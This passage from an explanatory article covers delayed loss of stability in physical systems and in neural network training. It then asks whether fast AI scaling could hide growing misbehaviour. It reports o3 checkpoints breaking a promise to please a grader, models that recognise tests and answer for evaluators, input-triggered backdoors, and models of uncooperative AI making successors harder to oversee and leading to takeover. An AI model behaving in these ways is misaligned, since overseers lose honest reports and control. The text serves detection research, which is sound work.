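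Near a Hopf bifurcation, noise also excites the system's natural oscillations. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (2026) describes how these oscillations become larger and more regular as the system approaches the bifurcation, which gives an additional warning in the frequency spectrum. *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) reports that the peak at the oscillation frequency still grows at a clear rate when the noise is correlated in time.

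### Six indicators in a heated tube

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested how well early warning signals work while the parameter keeps changing. They used a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. With a steady airflow, the tube had a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at a heater power of about 600 watts. They raised the heater voltage at constant rates of up to 240 millivolts per second while recording the pressure 10,000 times a second. On faster ramps, the jump came at a higher power, about 470 watts past the threshold at 120 millivolts per second. On the fastest ramps, the tube began to sound only after the heater had reached its final power and stayed there.

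They calculated six indicators over a moving window of one second, which covered at least 100 cycles of the sound.

| Indicator | What it measures | Behaviour before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | Size of the pressure fluctuations | Rose only at the jump |
| Variance | Square of that size, about the mean | Rose almost at the jump |
| Skewness | Asymmetry of the fluctuations | No significant change |
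| Kurtosis | Share of extreme values | Changed slightly before the jump, but not in the same direction on every ramp |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Similarity of successive measurements | Rose well before the jump |
| Hurst exponent | How fluctuations scale with the length of the record | Fell well before the jump |

The autocorrelation was near 0 for the irregular background noise and approached 1 for a steady tone. The Hurst exponent, measured over two to four cycles, fell from 0.2–0.5 to nearly 0. On very slow ramps, the exponent began to fall before the static threshold.

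Critical slowing down should raise both the autocorrelation and the variance, but only the autocorrelation gave an early warning. This is probably because the sensor recorded uncorrelated background noise along with a weak but growing oscillation. At this sampling rate, successive measurements of the oscillation are almost identical, so the autocorrelation is roughly the oscillation's share of the total variance. It reaches 0.4 when the total variance is still only 1.7 times the background. That rise is invisible on a plot scaled to the final oscillation. In the similar tube of Sreelatha and colleagues, the jump multiplied the mean square pressure by more than 5,000.

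If this explanation is right, the variance should also be proportional to 1/(1 − AC), where AC is the autocorrelation, and Pavithran and Sujith found that relation in both their measurements and their model. A sensitive variance alarm might therefore have gone off nearly as early. Autocorrelation has the practical advantage of running from 0 to 1, whereas a variance alarm requires knowing the background level in advance.

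### Less time on faster ramps

To compare ramp rates, Pavithran and Sujith measured the warning time from when the autocorrelation passed 0.4, or the Hurst exponent fell below 0.1, to when the sound grew fastest. This time varied with the ramp rate r as r^−0.76 for the autocorrelation and r^−0.84 for the Hurst exponent. A ramp ten times faster left about a sixth or a seventh as much time to respond. Measured in voltage, though, the warning came about 1.5 to 1.7 times further ahead of the jump. The exponents of r hardly changed when they changed the thresholds.

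The measured exponents lie between those of two simple cases. The warning time would vary as 1/r if the alarm and the jump came at fixed parameter values, and as 1/√r if both came during noise-limited growth past the threshold. Pavithran and Sujith's model also gave power laws, but with different exponents, so the measured values probably do not carry over to other systems.

Their check for false alarms was fairly easy to pass. They held the heater at constant powers far below the threshold, including 254 watts, and none of the indicators changed. A ramp that stops just short of the threshold would be a harder test, because the autocorrelation would really rise but no jump would follow.

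All these warning times give the time left before the jump rather than before the threshold. An alarm can therefore sound after the system has crossed the threshold, and if the operator then only stops the ramp, the oscillation will still develop.

### Later work on warning signals

Hobden and colleagues estimate the growth rate itself instead of relying on a rise in correlation. They record several variables at once and fit the equation

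X_(n+1) = c + AX_n + noise

where X_n is the list of measurements at step n, c is a constant and A is a matrix. If the time between steps is Δt, the eigenvalues of (ln A)/Δt are estimates of the system's own eigenvalues. Their real parts give the growth rates, and their imaginary parts reveal whether the approaching instability is an oscillation.

In a simulated ramp towards a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the estimated growth rate rose towards zero, as it should. Ordinary autocorrelation also gave a clear warning. The estimates ended just before the threshold, so they do not show how well the method would work during the delay. In principle, the same fit could give a positive growth rate then, because the linear equation still holds while the disturbance is small.

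Each estimate needs a window of data. A short window contains too few points for an accurate estimate, while a long one mixes measurements from different parameter values. The window in this simulation covered 25 time units, during which the parameter moved by 0.25. On a faster ramp, the estimate must be less accurate or more outdated.

Autocorrelation can also be misleading. In a singular Hopf bifurcation, a fast variable and a slow one become unstable together. When Hobden and colleagues simulated one, the slow variable's autocorrelation fell and the leading eigenvalue seemed to become more stable as the threshold approached. The useful warning sign was the rise of the second eigenvalue, which met the first before the pair crossed zero. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) studies the related problem at folds, where the number of variables and the differences in their speeds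 affect whether a warning is detectable.

According to Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, indicators based on slowing down fail or warn too late if the parameter moves quickly compared with the system. Such a system can be far from any steady state, so its fluctuations carry little information about that state's stability. The paper proposes measuring the system's distance from the moving boundary between starting points that lead to collapse and those that do not. In a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, this distance predicted collapse at least as well as simple thresholds. But calculating it requires a model of the system and the forcing's entire future course, which an observer often lacks.

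### Turning back in time

The entry–exit rule also determines whether reversing the parameter μ prevents the jump. No jump occurs if μ returns below zero before the accumulated growth cancels the accumulated decay. The disturbance keeps growing until μ is negative again, even while μ is decreasing.

Suppose the ramp rises from μ₀ at rate ε, turns at μ₁ and returns at rate k. The logarithm of the disturbance falls by μ₀²/2ε before the threshold, then rises by μ₁²/2ε on the way out and by μ₁²/2k on the way back. In the noiseless model, the retreat succeeds if

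μ₁²(1/ε + 1/k) < μ₀²/ε

The table gives the latest safe turning point for a ramp from −0.5 at ε = 0.001. The disturbance starts at 0.1, and its return to that size counts as a jump.

| Speed of the return | Latest turning point without noise | Latest turning point with noise of 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the ramp rate | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Equal to the ramp rate | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Ten times the ramp rate | 0.48 | 0.16 |
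| Instantaneous | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With noise, and if μ is lowered as fast as it was raised, the latest point at which turning back prevents the jump is μ = 0.12, about 50 time units before the jump would have occurred. The disturbance is then still only about 0.0001. If the operator waits until it reaches 0.001, at μ = 0.14, the jump happens on the way back, at about μ = 0.10.

Such an overshoot is more limited at a fold. Ritchie and colleagues cite an inverse-square law relating how far a parameter can exceed a fold without causing a collapse to how long it stays past the fold. Doubling that time reduces the permissible overshoot to a quarter.

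### Crossing quickly or retreating late

If the system is stable again beyond the unstable range, the operator can cross that range instead of turning back. Bonciolini and Noiray did this in the gas burner whose 0.16-second ramp almost suppressed the sound. They raised the airflow from 12.5 to 20 grams per second, which took the burner into the unstable range through one supercritical Hopf bifurcation and out through another. They repeated each ramp 50 times. In their model, a fast crossing kept the average amplitude below a chosen danger level even when some runs exceeded it.

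Growth rates in such burners are typically 0.1% to 2% of the angular frequency. By their rule of thumb, the ramp must take less than 50 to 1,000 cycles, or 0.2 to 4 seconds at 250 Hz. The quantity that determines stability must also change that fast. In an earlier version of the burner, stability depended on the temperature of the chamber walls, which warmed slowly however quickly the fuel flow changed, so a fast ramp could not avoid the oscillation.

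Bonciolini and colleagues used their model of a subcritical burner to simulate the opposite strategy, a controller that acts only when the oscillation reaches a danger level. Many engine control systems work this way because they monitor the sound pressure in the chamber. In the simulation, the growth rate rose at either 10 or 50 rad/s². As soon as the amplitude passed the danger level, the controller lowered the growth rate at 50 rad/s².

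The controller restored quiet in both cases, but the faster ramp doubled the average time above the danger level and increased the mean released energy ninefold. On the faster ramp, the oscillation typically reached the danger level at a higher growth rate, where the loud state is stronger, so the controller had to reduce the growth rate further. Returning to the static threshold would not have been enough, because in this model the loud state exists down to a growth rate of −2. Bonciolini and colleagues therefore advise engineers to change operating conditions slowly, especially when testing a new combustor.

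### Feedback that makes the threshold visible

Berglund approached the problem as one of design, for an ageing device whose properties drift slowly through a Hopf bifurcation. The delay hides the loss of stability until the large oscillations begin, when it may be too late to switch the device off.

Feedback that lowers the growth rate only moves the threshold to a later time. Feedback that acts only through nonlinear terms does not change the delay, since the disturbance is too small for those terms to matter. Berglund instead slows the rotation until its frequency is zero at the threshold. The maximum delay is proportional to that frequency, so the buffer point moves back to the threshold and the delay disappears.

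In Berglund's example, the eigenvalues without control are about μ ± 0.45i. With control they are μ ± √(2.5μ), which are complex below the threshold, zero at it and real above it. Just past the threshold, one of them is much larger than μ, so the system leaves its old state almost at once. A nonlinear part of the feedback creates new stable steady states nearby, so the system moves to one of these instead of jumping to a large oscillation. They are about √(2.5μ) from the old state, which is already 0.16 at μ = 0.01. An observer sees the steady state shift and can switch off the device.

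Without rotation, the slow drift of the old steady state pushes the system to one side, as it does at the steady bifurcations described earlier. Berglund's theorem therefore requires the steady state to move as the parameter changes.

The feedback must also change quickly enough with the parameter. If the coefficient is reduced from 2.5 to 2, the system keeps oscillating around the new state at constant amplitude, and at 0.5 it soon escapes to the large oscillation. The designer has to set three quantities precisely. Some errors are harmless and make the shift come slightly early, but others let a Hopf bifurcation happen first, unnoticed, which brings back the risk of a jump. The evidence consists of a proof and simulations, with no test on a physical device.

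### A satellite model in which the warning comes late

*Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, November 2026) describes a similar detection problem in a model of satellites and debris in low Earth orbit. The control parameter is the launch rate, and the observable is the number of debris fragments. Satellites can steer around fragments, but less reliably as the fragments multiply. The model therefore has two stable states over a range of launch rates, one with little debris and one with a lot.

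The low-debris state disappears in a fold, not a delayed Hopf bifurcation, but the fragment count still lags. If the launch rate rises at rate ε, the count stays low after the fold for a time proportional to ε^−⅓, and the launch rate overshoots in proportion to ε^⅔, as in the standard fold example. At ε = 10^−5, the fragment count takes about 385 time units to reach the high-debris level, while the launch rate rises only about 0.004 above the tipping point of 2.51. Once the debris has built up, operators have to cut the launch rate by 26% to return to the low-debris state. Gopalan and Honnappa conclude that operators should watch the launch rate instead of the fragment count.

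They also tested rules that limit launches automatically. Launching less when there are more working satellites backfires, because collisions destroy satellites and the rule then permits more launches. Limiting launches according to the fragment count can remove the second stable state. The least restrictive rule of this kind lengthens the lag to about 1,250 time units at ε = 10^−5, but the fragment count now climbs steadily, and lowering the launch rate reverses the rise. A stricter version, which cuts launches exponentially as fragments accumulate, reduces the lag to about 2.5 time units at every ramp rate they tried, but it blocks more launches.

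## Could fast scaling hide an instability that an AI system has already crossed?

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that reduce a measure of error called the loss. Training becomes unstable if the steps are too long, so a gradual increase in step length is a ramp, and the theory of delayed loss of stability applies directly. The theory also suggests a more speculative worry that, if AI capability rises quickly, a system might still look well behaved for a time after its good behaviour has become unstable.

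### Gradient descent with a rising step size

Gradient descent moves the weights downhill on the loss by a distance proportional to the slope. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the slope at a distance e from the bottom is λe. With a step size η, known as the learning rate, each step subtracts ηλe from the error e:

e_(n+1) = (1 − ηλ)e_n

At ηλ = 0.5, the error halves with each step. At ηλ = 1.5, each step overshoots the bottom and ends half as far away on the other side. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows as its sign alternates. This is a period-doubling instability, like the one in the clarinet map, rather than a Hopf bifurcation, because the error has no rotation frequency of its own.

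Suppose that ηλ rises slowly from 1.5. The size of the factor, ηλ − 1, then rises from 0.5 to 1 at the threshold. By the rule for maps, the error regains its starting size when the factor's size is about 1.60, so the exit is near ηλ = 2.60. If ηλ rises by 0.001 per step, it reaches the threshold after 500 steps, when the error is about 2 × 10^−67 of its starting size. The error takes about 600 more steps to return to its starting size.

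Real training is much noisier than that, because developers usually estimate the slope at each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. On the same ramp, noise of 0.001 per step would bring the error to 0.1 at about ηλ = 2.07. The curvature also changes as the weights move, which can lengthen the unstable period or end it.

### The lag before a loss spike

A loss spike is a sudden surge in the loss that later subsides. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, measured when spikes occur relative to the stability threshold. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared slope. When slopes become small, v falls and the steps lengthen relative to the slope. Adam itself therefore ramps the control parameter, even where the curvature is constant.

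A setting called β₂ determines how slowly v responds to new slopes. In a one-dimensional valley with β₂ = 0.99, the effective ηλ crossed its threshold at step 782 and the slopes began to grow. But v kept falling until step 845, because old values still dominated the average. At the rate v was falling, the effective ηλ would have been about 37% above the threshold by then. The slopes were not large enough to raise v until that point. The rise in v then shortened the steps and let the loss recover.

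With a faster average (β₂ = 0.5) and less momentum, the same valley produced small oscillations around the threshold and no spikes. So the slow correction let the error build up into a spike. In a language model with 187 million weights, lowering β₂ also made spikes less frequent.

A small neural network trained with Adam crossed the threshold at epoch 179 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and its loss spiked at epoch 184. In another small network, the effective curvature exceeded the threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. A network's weights can move in many directions, and at first only the one with the largest curvature is unstable. The loss can keep falling along the others until the slope lines up with the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the slope, which predicted the spikes better than the largest curvature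 did.

Momentum is one likely reason the lag is only five epochs. Adam averages recent slopes, which raises the threshold but makes the error grow much faster beyond it. In Bai and colleagues' equations, with the usual momentum setting of 0.9, a curvature 1% above the threshold multiplies the error by about 1.17 per step. Without momentum, the multiplier is only 1.02 at 1% above the corresponding threshold.

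Minibatch noise shortens the lag and makes it harder to measure. When Bai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, the measured curvature fluctuated too much to predict individual spikes. When they required the curvature to stay above the threshold for three consecutive measurements, the crossings matched all seven spikes. These experiments show that the crossing and the spike are separate events. They do not test the entry–exit rule, because Adam itself determined the speed and starting point of each ramp.

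### Warm-up and changing curvature

Warm-up is a deliberate ramp. Developers begin training with a tiny learning rate and raise it to its peak over the first part of the run. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, worked out what this does in valleys of constant curvature. If the peak value of ηλ is above 2, the error grows after warm-up, but it can still finish no larger than it began if warm-up has shrunk it enough. Writing α for the peak value of ηλ, the smallest sufficient warm-up, as a fraction of the whole run, is

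α ln(α − 1) / [α + ln(α − 1)]

This is the entry–exit rule for a ramp that rises steadily from zero and then stops.

| Peak value of ηλ | Smallest share of the run spent on warm-up |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 9% |
| 2.2 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 35% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 4.59 | 100% |

The last row gives the exit for a ramp that never stops. Beyond that exit, total growth exceeds total decay even if warm-up lasts the entire run.

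In language models with 60 to 350 million weights, higher peak learning rates, larger models and smaller batches all required longer warm-ups to avoid failure. The best runs spent 23% to 39% of their 128,000 updates on warm-up, much more than they needed to avoid failure. Topollai and Choromanska attribute the benefit of the extra warm-up to directions just below the threshold, where the error shrinks faster during warm-up than at the peak rate.

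The formula leaves out noise, which keeps the error too large for a long warm-up to protect a run that then stays above the threshold. Falling curvature better explains why warm-up makes high learning rates safe. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that training begins in sharp regions of the loss and moves to flatter ones, so a learning rate that is dangerous at first becomes harmless later. If the learning rate rises too early, the loss spikes or stalls. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warm-ups lasting 1–5% of training gave unstable runs, while 10% gave noticeably smoother ones.

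Falling curvature can bring ηλ back below 2 before the error becomes large, which ends the unstable period without a jump. In other runs, the curvature rises until ηλ is close to 2, then ηλ stays near 2 while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a pattern called the edge of stability. The growing error can move the weights to flatter regions, which restores stability. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), curvature rises in this way only if it starts below the level at which it would settle, which may explain why some studies see curvature rise and others see it fall.

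### What masking would require

To apply the theory to AI behaviour, treat good behaviour as the steady state and rising capability as the ramp. A disturbance is a departure from good behaviour, such as cheating on a task. Suppose that beyond some level of capability, such departures begin to spread instead of dying out. A delay could hide the change under these conditions:

- Something that persists, such as a model's weights, carries the disturbance from one level of capability to the next.
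- Before the threshold, training or correction has been shrinking the disturbance.
- New disturbances are small, since otherwise they, and not the earlier decay, set its size.
- Growth past the threshold is slow enough for capability to rise substantially before anyone notices a problem.

The argument also assumes that such a threshold exists. A model's behaviour can instead worsen gradually as the model becomes more capable, without any change in whether disturbances grow or shrink. A rising rate of misbehaviour therefore does not by itself show that a system has lost stability.

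### Traits during one long training run

A training run clearly has a persistent state, its weights. The disturbance could be the share of outputs that show an unwanted trait. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A trait can spread during this training even if the grader never rewards it directly.

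*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Its simplest experiment trained a table of action probabilities with a reward that depended only on an action's quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and rarer if they tended to accompany low quality. Training could not change how common a trait was if no action displayed it.

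For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the equation takes the form

dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

where p is the trait's share of outputs and s is its advantage under training. While p is small, this is the linear model, with s as the growth rate. An advantage might turn positive if, for example, a weak model is usually caught cheating but a stronger one usually gets away with it. The entry–exit rule then gives the time at which the trait returns to its original share.

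The table follows a trait that starts in 1% of outputs while s rises from −0.05 by 0.0001 per step. In the last column, training on other tasks keeps producing the trait, so it never appears in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs.

| Step | Advantage s | Share without new cases | Share with new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 1% | 1% |
| 250 | −0.025 | 0.00009% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.000004% | 0.01% |
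| 750 | 0.025 | 0.00009% | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1% | 96% |
| 1,100 | 0.06 | 71% | Over 99% |

At step 750, the trait has been spreading for 250 steps. A test of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly miss it in the third column but would find about two cases in the fourth. The trait's growth rate is a real number with no rotation, so this is a steady bifurcation, where repeated pushes in the same direction add up. New cases therefore shorten the delay considerably.

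Yang (2026) also links the appearance of structure in a network's internal representations to a steady bifurcation, the supercritical pitchfork. The paper tracks how close the network is to the bifurcation point, although both the network's state and the threshold move during training. This structure is learned knowledge, not misbehaviour, but the same sensitivity to small pushes would limit any delay.

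### Measurements of reward-seeking

The best measurements of an unwanted trait at different stages of a large training run are of reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

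Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of each saved version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the reverse was true. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

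| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to the supposed wishes of its grader. Its preference for the grader also tended to increase during training across 14 coding tests that involved harmless choices of programming style. The results changed little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, which suggests that training mainly increased attention to the grader.

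This is evidence that a trait can grow during reinforcement learning, but not evidence of a delay. The early version already sided with the grader somewhat, and the average over the coding tests rose during the run with no sign of a long quiet period followed by a jump. The study also did not identify a point at which reward-seeking changed from shrinking to growing, so no one can say how late it appeared.

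The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with saved versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same increase.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It does not address whether changes in a trait's frequency come late, so it does not establish a delay either, but it could help researchers look for one. If the measured pressure on a trait had turned positive while the trait was still too rare to observe, the model would be in the position shown at step 750 above.

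A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that making reward-seeking less likely at the start does not prevent it from dominating if the training is diverse enough. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Dependence on the starting state resembles the memory effect but can occur without a ramp.

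### New models trained from scratch

When developers train a new model from random weights, they discard the old model's state, including any disturbance that was shrinking or growing in its weights. A delay therefore cannot build up from one model to the next, even if each is more capable than the last. The sequence is more like a set of separate experiments at different parameter values than one continuous ramp.

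Each new model can still go through a delay during its own training. It can also change during deployment if it has a memory, continues to learn or works on a task long enough for errors to build up. But these delays occur within one system, and replacing that system resets them.

Short gaps between releases can therefore either stop a fault from becoming common or let several models be released before anyone notices it. Suppose a fault begins in one action in a million and doubles every month, so that it reaches 1% of actions after about 13 months. If the developer replaced the model every three months with one that inherited nothing, the fault would start again each time and never become common. If each model passed the fault to the next, the developer would release four more models before it reached 1%, and might take its absence from the tests as evidence that scaling was safe.

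In practice, when developers replace a model, they reuse training data, software and methods, and may start the new model from an older one's weights. Whether a fault survives the replacement depends on which of these carries it. A fault in a shared data set can survive even if every weight is new, but one that depends on a particular arrangement of weights probably cannot.

### Loops that outlast a model

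If models train on the outputs of earlier models or help to build their successors, they form a loop that can carry a disturbance from one generation to the next. Each generation then multiplies the share of a small fault by some factor, as in an iterated map, and the fault spreads once that factor exceeds 1.

Suppose the factor starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 per generation. A fault that begins at 1% falls to 0.15% by the time the factor reaches 1. It exceeds 1% again when the factor is 1.7, seven generations after the crossing. The delay is substantial, but the fault never becomes extremely rare, so a test of several thousand cases would find it in every generation. For the fault to become rarer, the correction would have to be stronger or there would have to be many more generations before the threshold.

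*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, describes a loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research. The model divides this work between cooperative systems, which help people find and correct faults, and uncooperative ones, which make their successors harder to oversee. Each kind helps produce more of itself. Cooperative systems also accidentally produce some uncooperative ones, an effect termed leakage.

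In the central case, about a quarter of the AI work eventually becomes uncooperative. The companion article *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* says that making uncooperative work only 3–4% more effective at reproducing itself would lead to a full takeover. The author puts little weight on these numbers as forecasts because the outcome depends strongly on leakage and self-reproduction, which are both poorly known.

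The model meets some of the conditions for a delay. The loop persists when individual models are replaced, and monitoring and repair can shrink the uncooperative share. But EleutherAI treats leakage as constant, so it acts as a steady push that keeps the disturbance from becoming very small and adds to its growth past a threshold. This fits EleutherAI's finding that failure is "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow".

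EleutherAI measures progress from the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the median failing case, uncooperative behaviour passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much as people, about 1.4 years after that point if growth is exponential. In the fastest cases, this happens about five months after that point. People could have little time to respond even though the model contains no long hidden phase followed by a jump.

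### How far does the analogy hold?

A published comparison between AI growth and a ramped bifurcation already exists, but it uses a fold. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) represents AI capability by a variable X that outside investment, computing power and data push upwards:

X′ = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX), with F = rt

Here F is the push and r is its ramp rate, while a, p and q are constants that determine resistance, self-reinforcing growth and eventual saturation. In one example without saturation, the slow-growth state disappears at a fold near time 270, and capability starts to grow rapidly somewhat later. The standard formula for a fold gives a lag of about 44 time units, during which the push rises by about a sixth. With saturation, capability rises quickly and then levels off.

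The equation is an illustration, and its constants do not come from data on AI. The jump it describes is in capability itself, which is a different possibility from hidden misbehaviour. Nobody has tested whether rising capability could conceal a Hopf instability in behaviour, or identified the pair of complex eigenvalues that such an instability requires.

The case for concern is stronger for short delays than for long ones. Developers test models for a limited time, while users may run them for much longer. Developers cannot tell from a low rate of misbehaviour in a test whether that rate is rising or falling. If a fault takes months to spread and the loop that carries it moves to more capable models in the meantime, the fault can emerge in a more powerful system than the one where it became unstable. Strong correction could make this worse in a noiseless system, because the fault would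 start growing from a lower level and so take longer to emerge.

In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, but every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. Some of the uncertainty comes from monitoring that misses misbehaviour, which delays warnings even without a delayed loss of stability. A developer looking only at the test results could not tell which had caused the delay.

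A long delay needs quiet conditions, which AI systems rarely have. Users give a deployed model many unusual instructions and tasks, which act as noise if they continually provoke small departures from good behaviour. The tasks in a long training run do the same. If a model performs 100 million actions a day, a fault in one action per million occurs about 100 times a day. That is too often for an extreme delay, although people still have to recognise the fault.

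Some delay can remain despite noise, especially on a fast ramp, but growth from a visible or nearly visible level is much less alarming than growth from 10^−55. Long delays before an instability shows in behaviour are therefore unlikely under ordinary conditions. A moderate delay is most plausible in a persistent loop with strong correction, little leakage and few independent checks.

### Hidden defects are different

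A model can also contain a fault that stays hidden for reasons unrelated to a ramp. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor may be fully formed when training ends and remain unchanged for years. The misbehavior then appears suddenly because someone supplies the trigger, not because a small disturbance has slowly grown.

Reward-seeking can stay hidden in a similar way. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A change in the grader can reveal the difference at once. But some models recognise tests and choose the answer they expect evaluators to prefer, so even a test designed to reveal the difference can fail.

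A backdoor and a delayed instability call for different tests. Testing a wider range of inputs may reveal a backdoor, but waiting longer with the same inputs will not unless the trigger happens to occur. A delayed instability should grow under unchanged conditions as long as the process that drives it continues. Both can occur together, since reinforcement learning could slowly make a conditional fault more common while ordinary tests still miss it.

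### Tests that carry over

The detection tests for physical systems have counterparts here, but pausing the ramp is easy to misapply. Freezing a model's weights stops the process that might make an unwanted trait spread during training. To test for a delay, developers would have to keep training while holding the training conditions fixed, including the mix of tasks, their difficulty and the strength of correction. If the trait kept spreading, rising capability could not be the immediate cause. For a research loop, developers would let several generations of systems build their successors without increasing their capability.

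Holding conditions fixed is difficult because training usually makes a model more capable. Developers could limit capability gains by repeating tasks the model already handles well, though the model may also learn to exploit them. Starting several such runs from different saved versions of the model would show whether the trait's growth rate changes sign.

Tests of systems that retain information or act for a long time should last long enough for the slowest important fault to become visible. The fault that doubles every month becomes only about 1.4 times as frequent during a two-week test, which is too small a change to detect if the fault starts at one in a million. Observing more actions or using a more sensitive measurement can compensate for a short test.

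Measurements of a model's internals may be sensitive enough to track a growing tendency before it affects many outputs, if researchers know what to look for. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which unstated reasoning about graders increased over training. Changing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour.

Researchers could test stability most directly by adding a small, known amount of a harmless trait to a copy of a model and continuing ordinary training. If the trait faded, training would be damping it at that stage. If it grew, the model would be past the threshold for that trait. Repeating the experiment at several stages would locate the crossing. Højmark and colleagues already change a model's beliefs and measure its response, but a stability test would also require training the model further to see whether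 the response grows or fades.

For loops across models, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends estimating the "reproduction numbers" of uncooperative behaviours, meaning how much of a behaviour each generation passes on. These are the multiplying factors in the map. The paper also recommends preserving old models and retesting them with newer methods. If better tests found more faults in an unchanged old model, the original tests must have missed them. A fault rate that rose between generations under the same test would suggest growth, but a perturbation would still be needed to distinguish self-sustaining growth from a steady increase in leakage.
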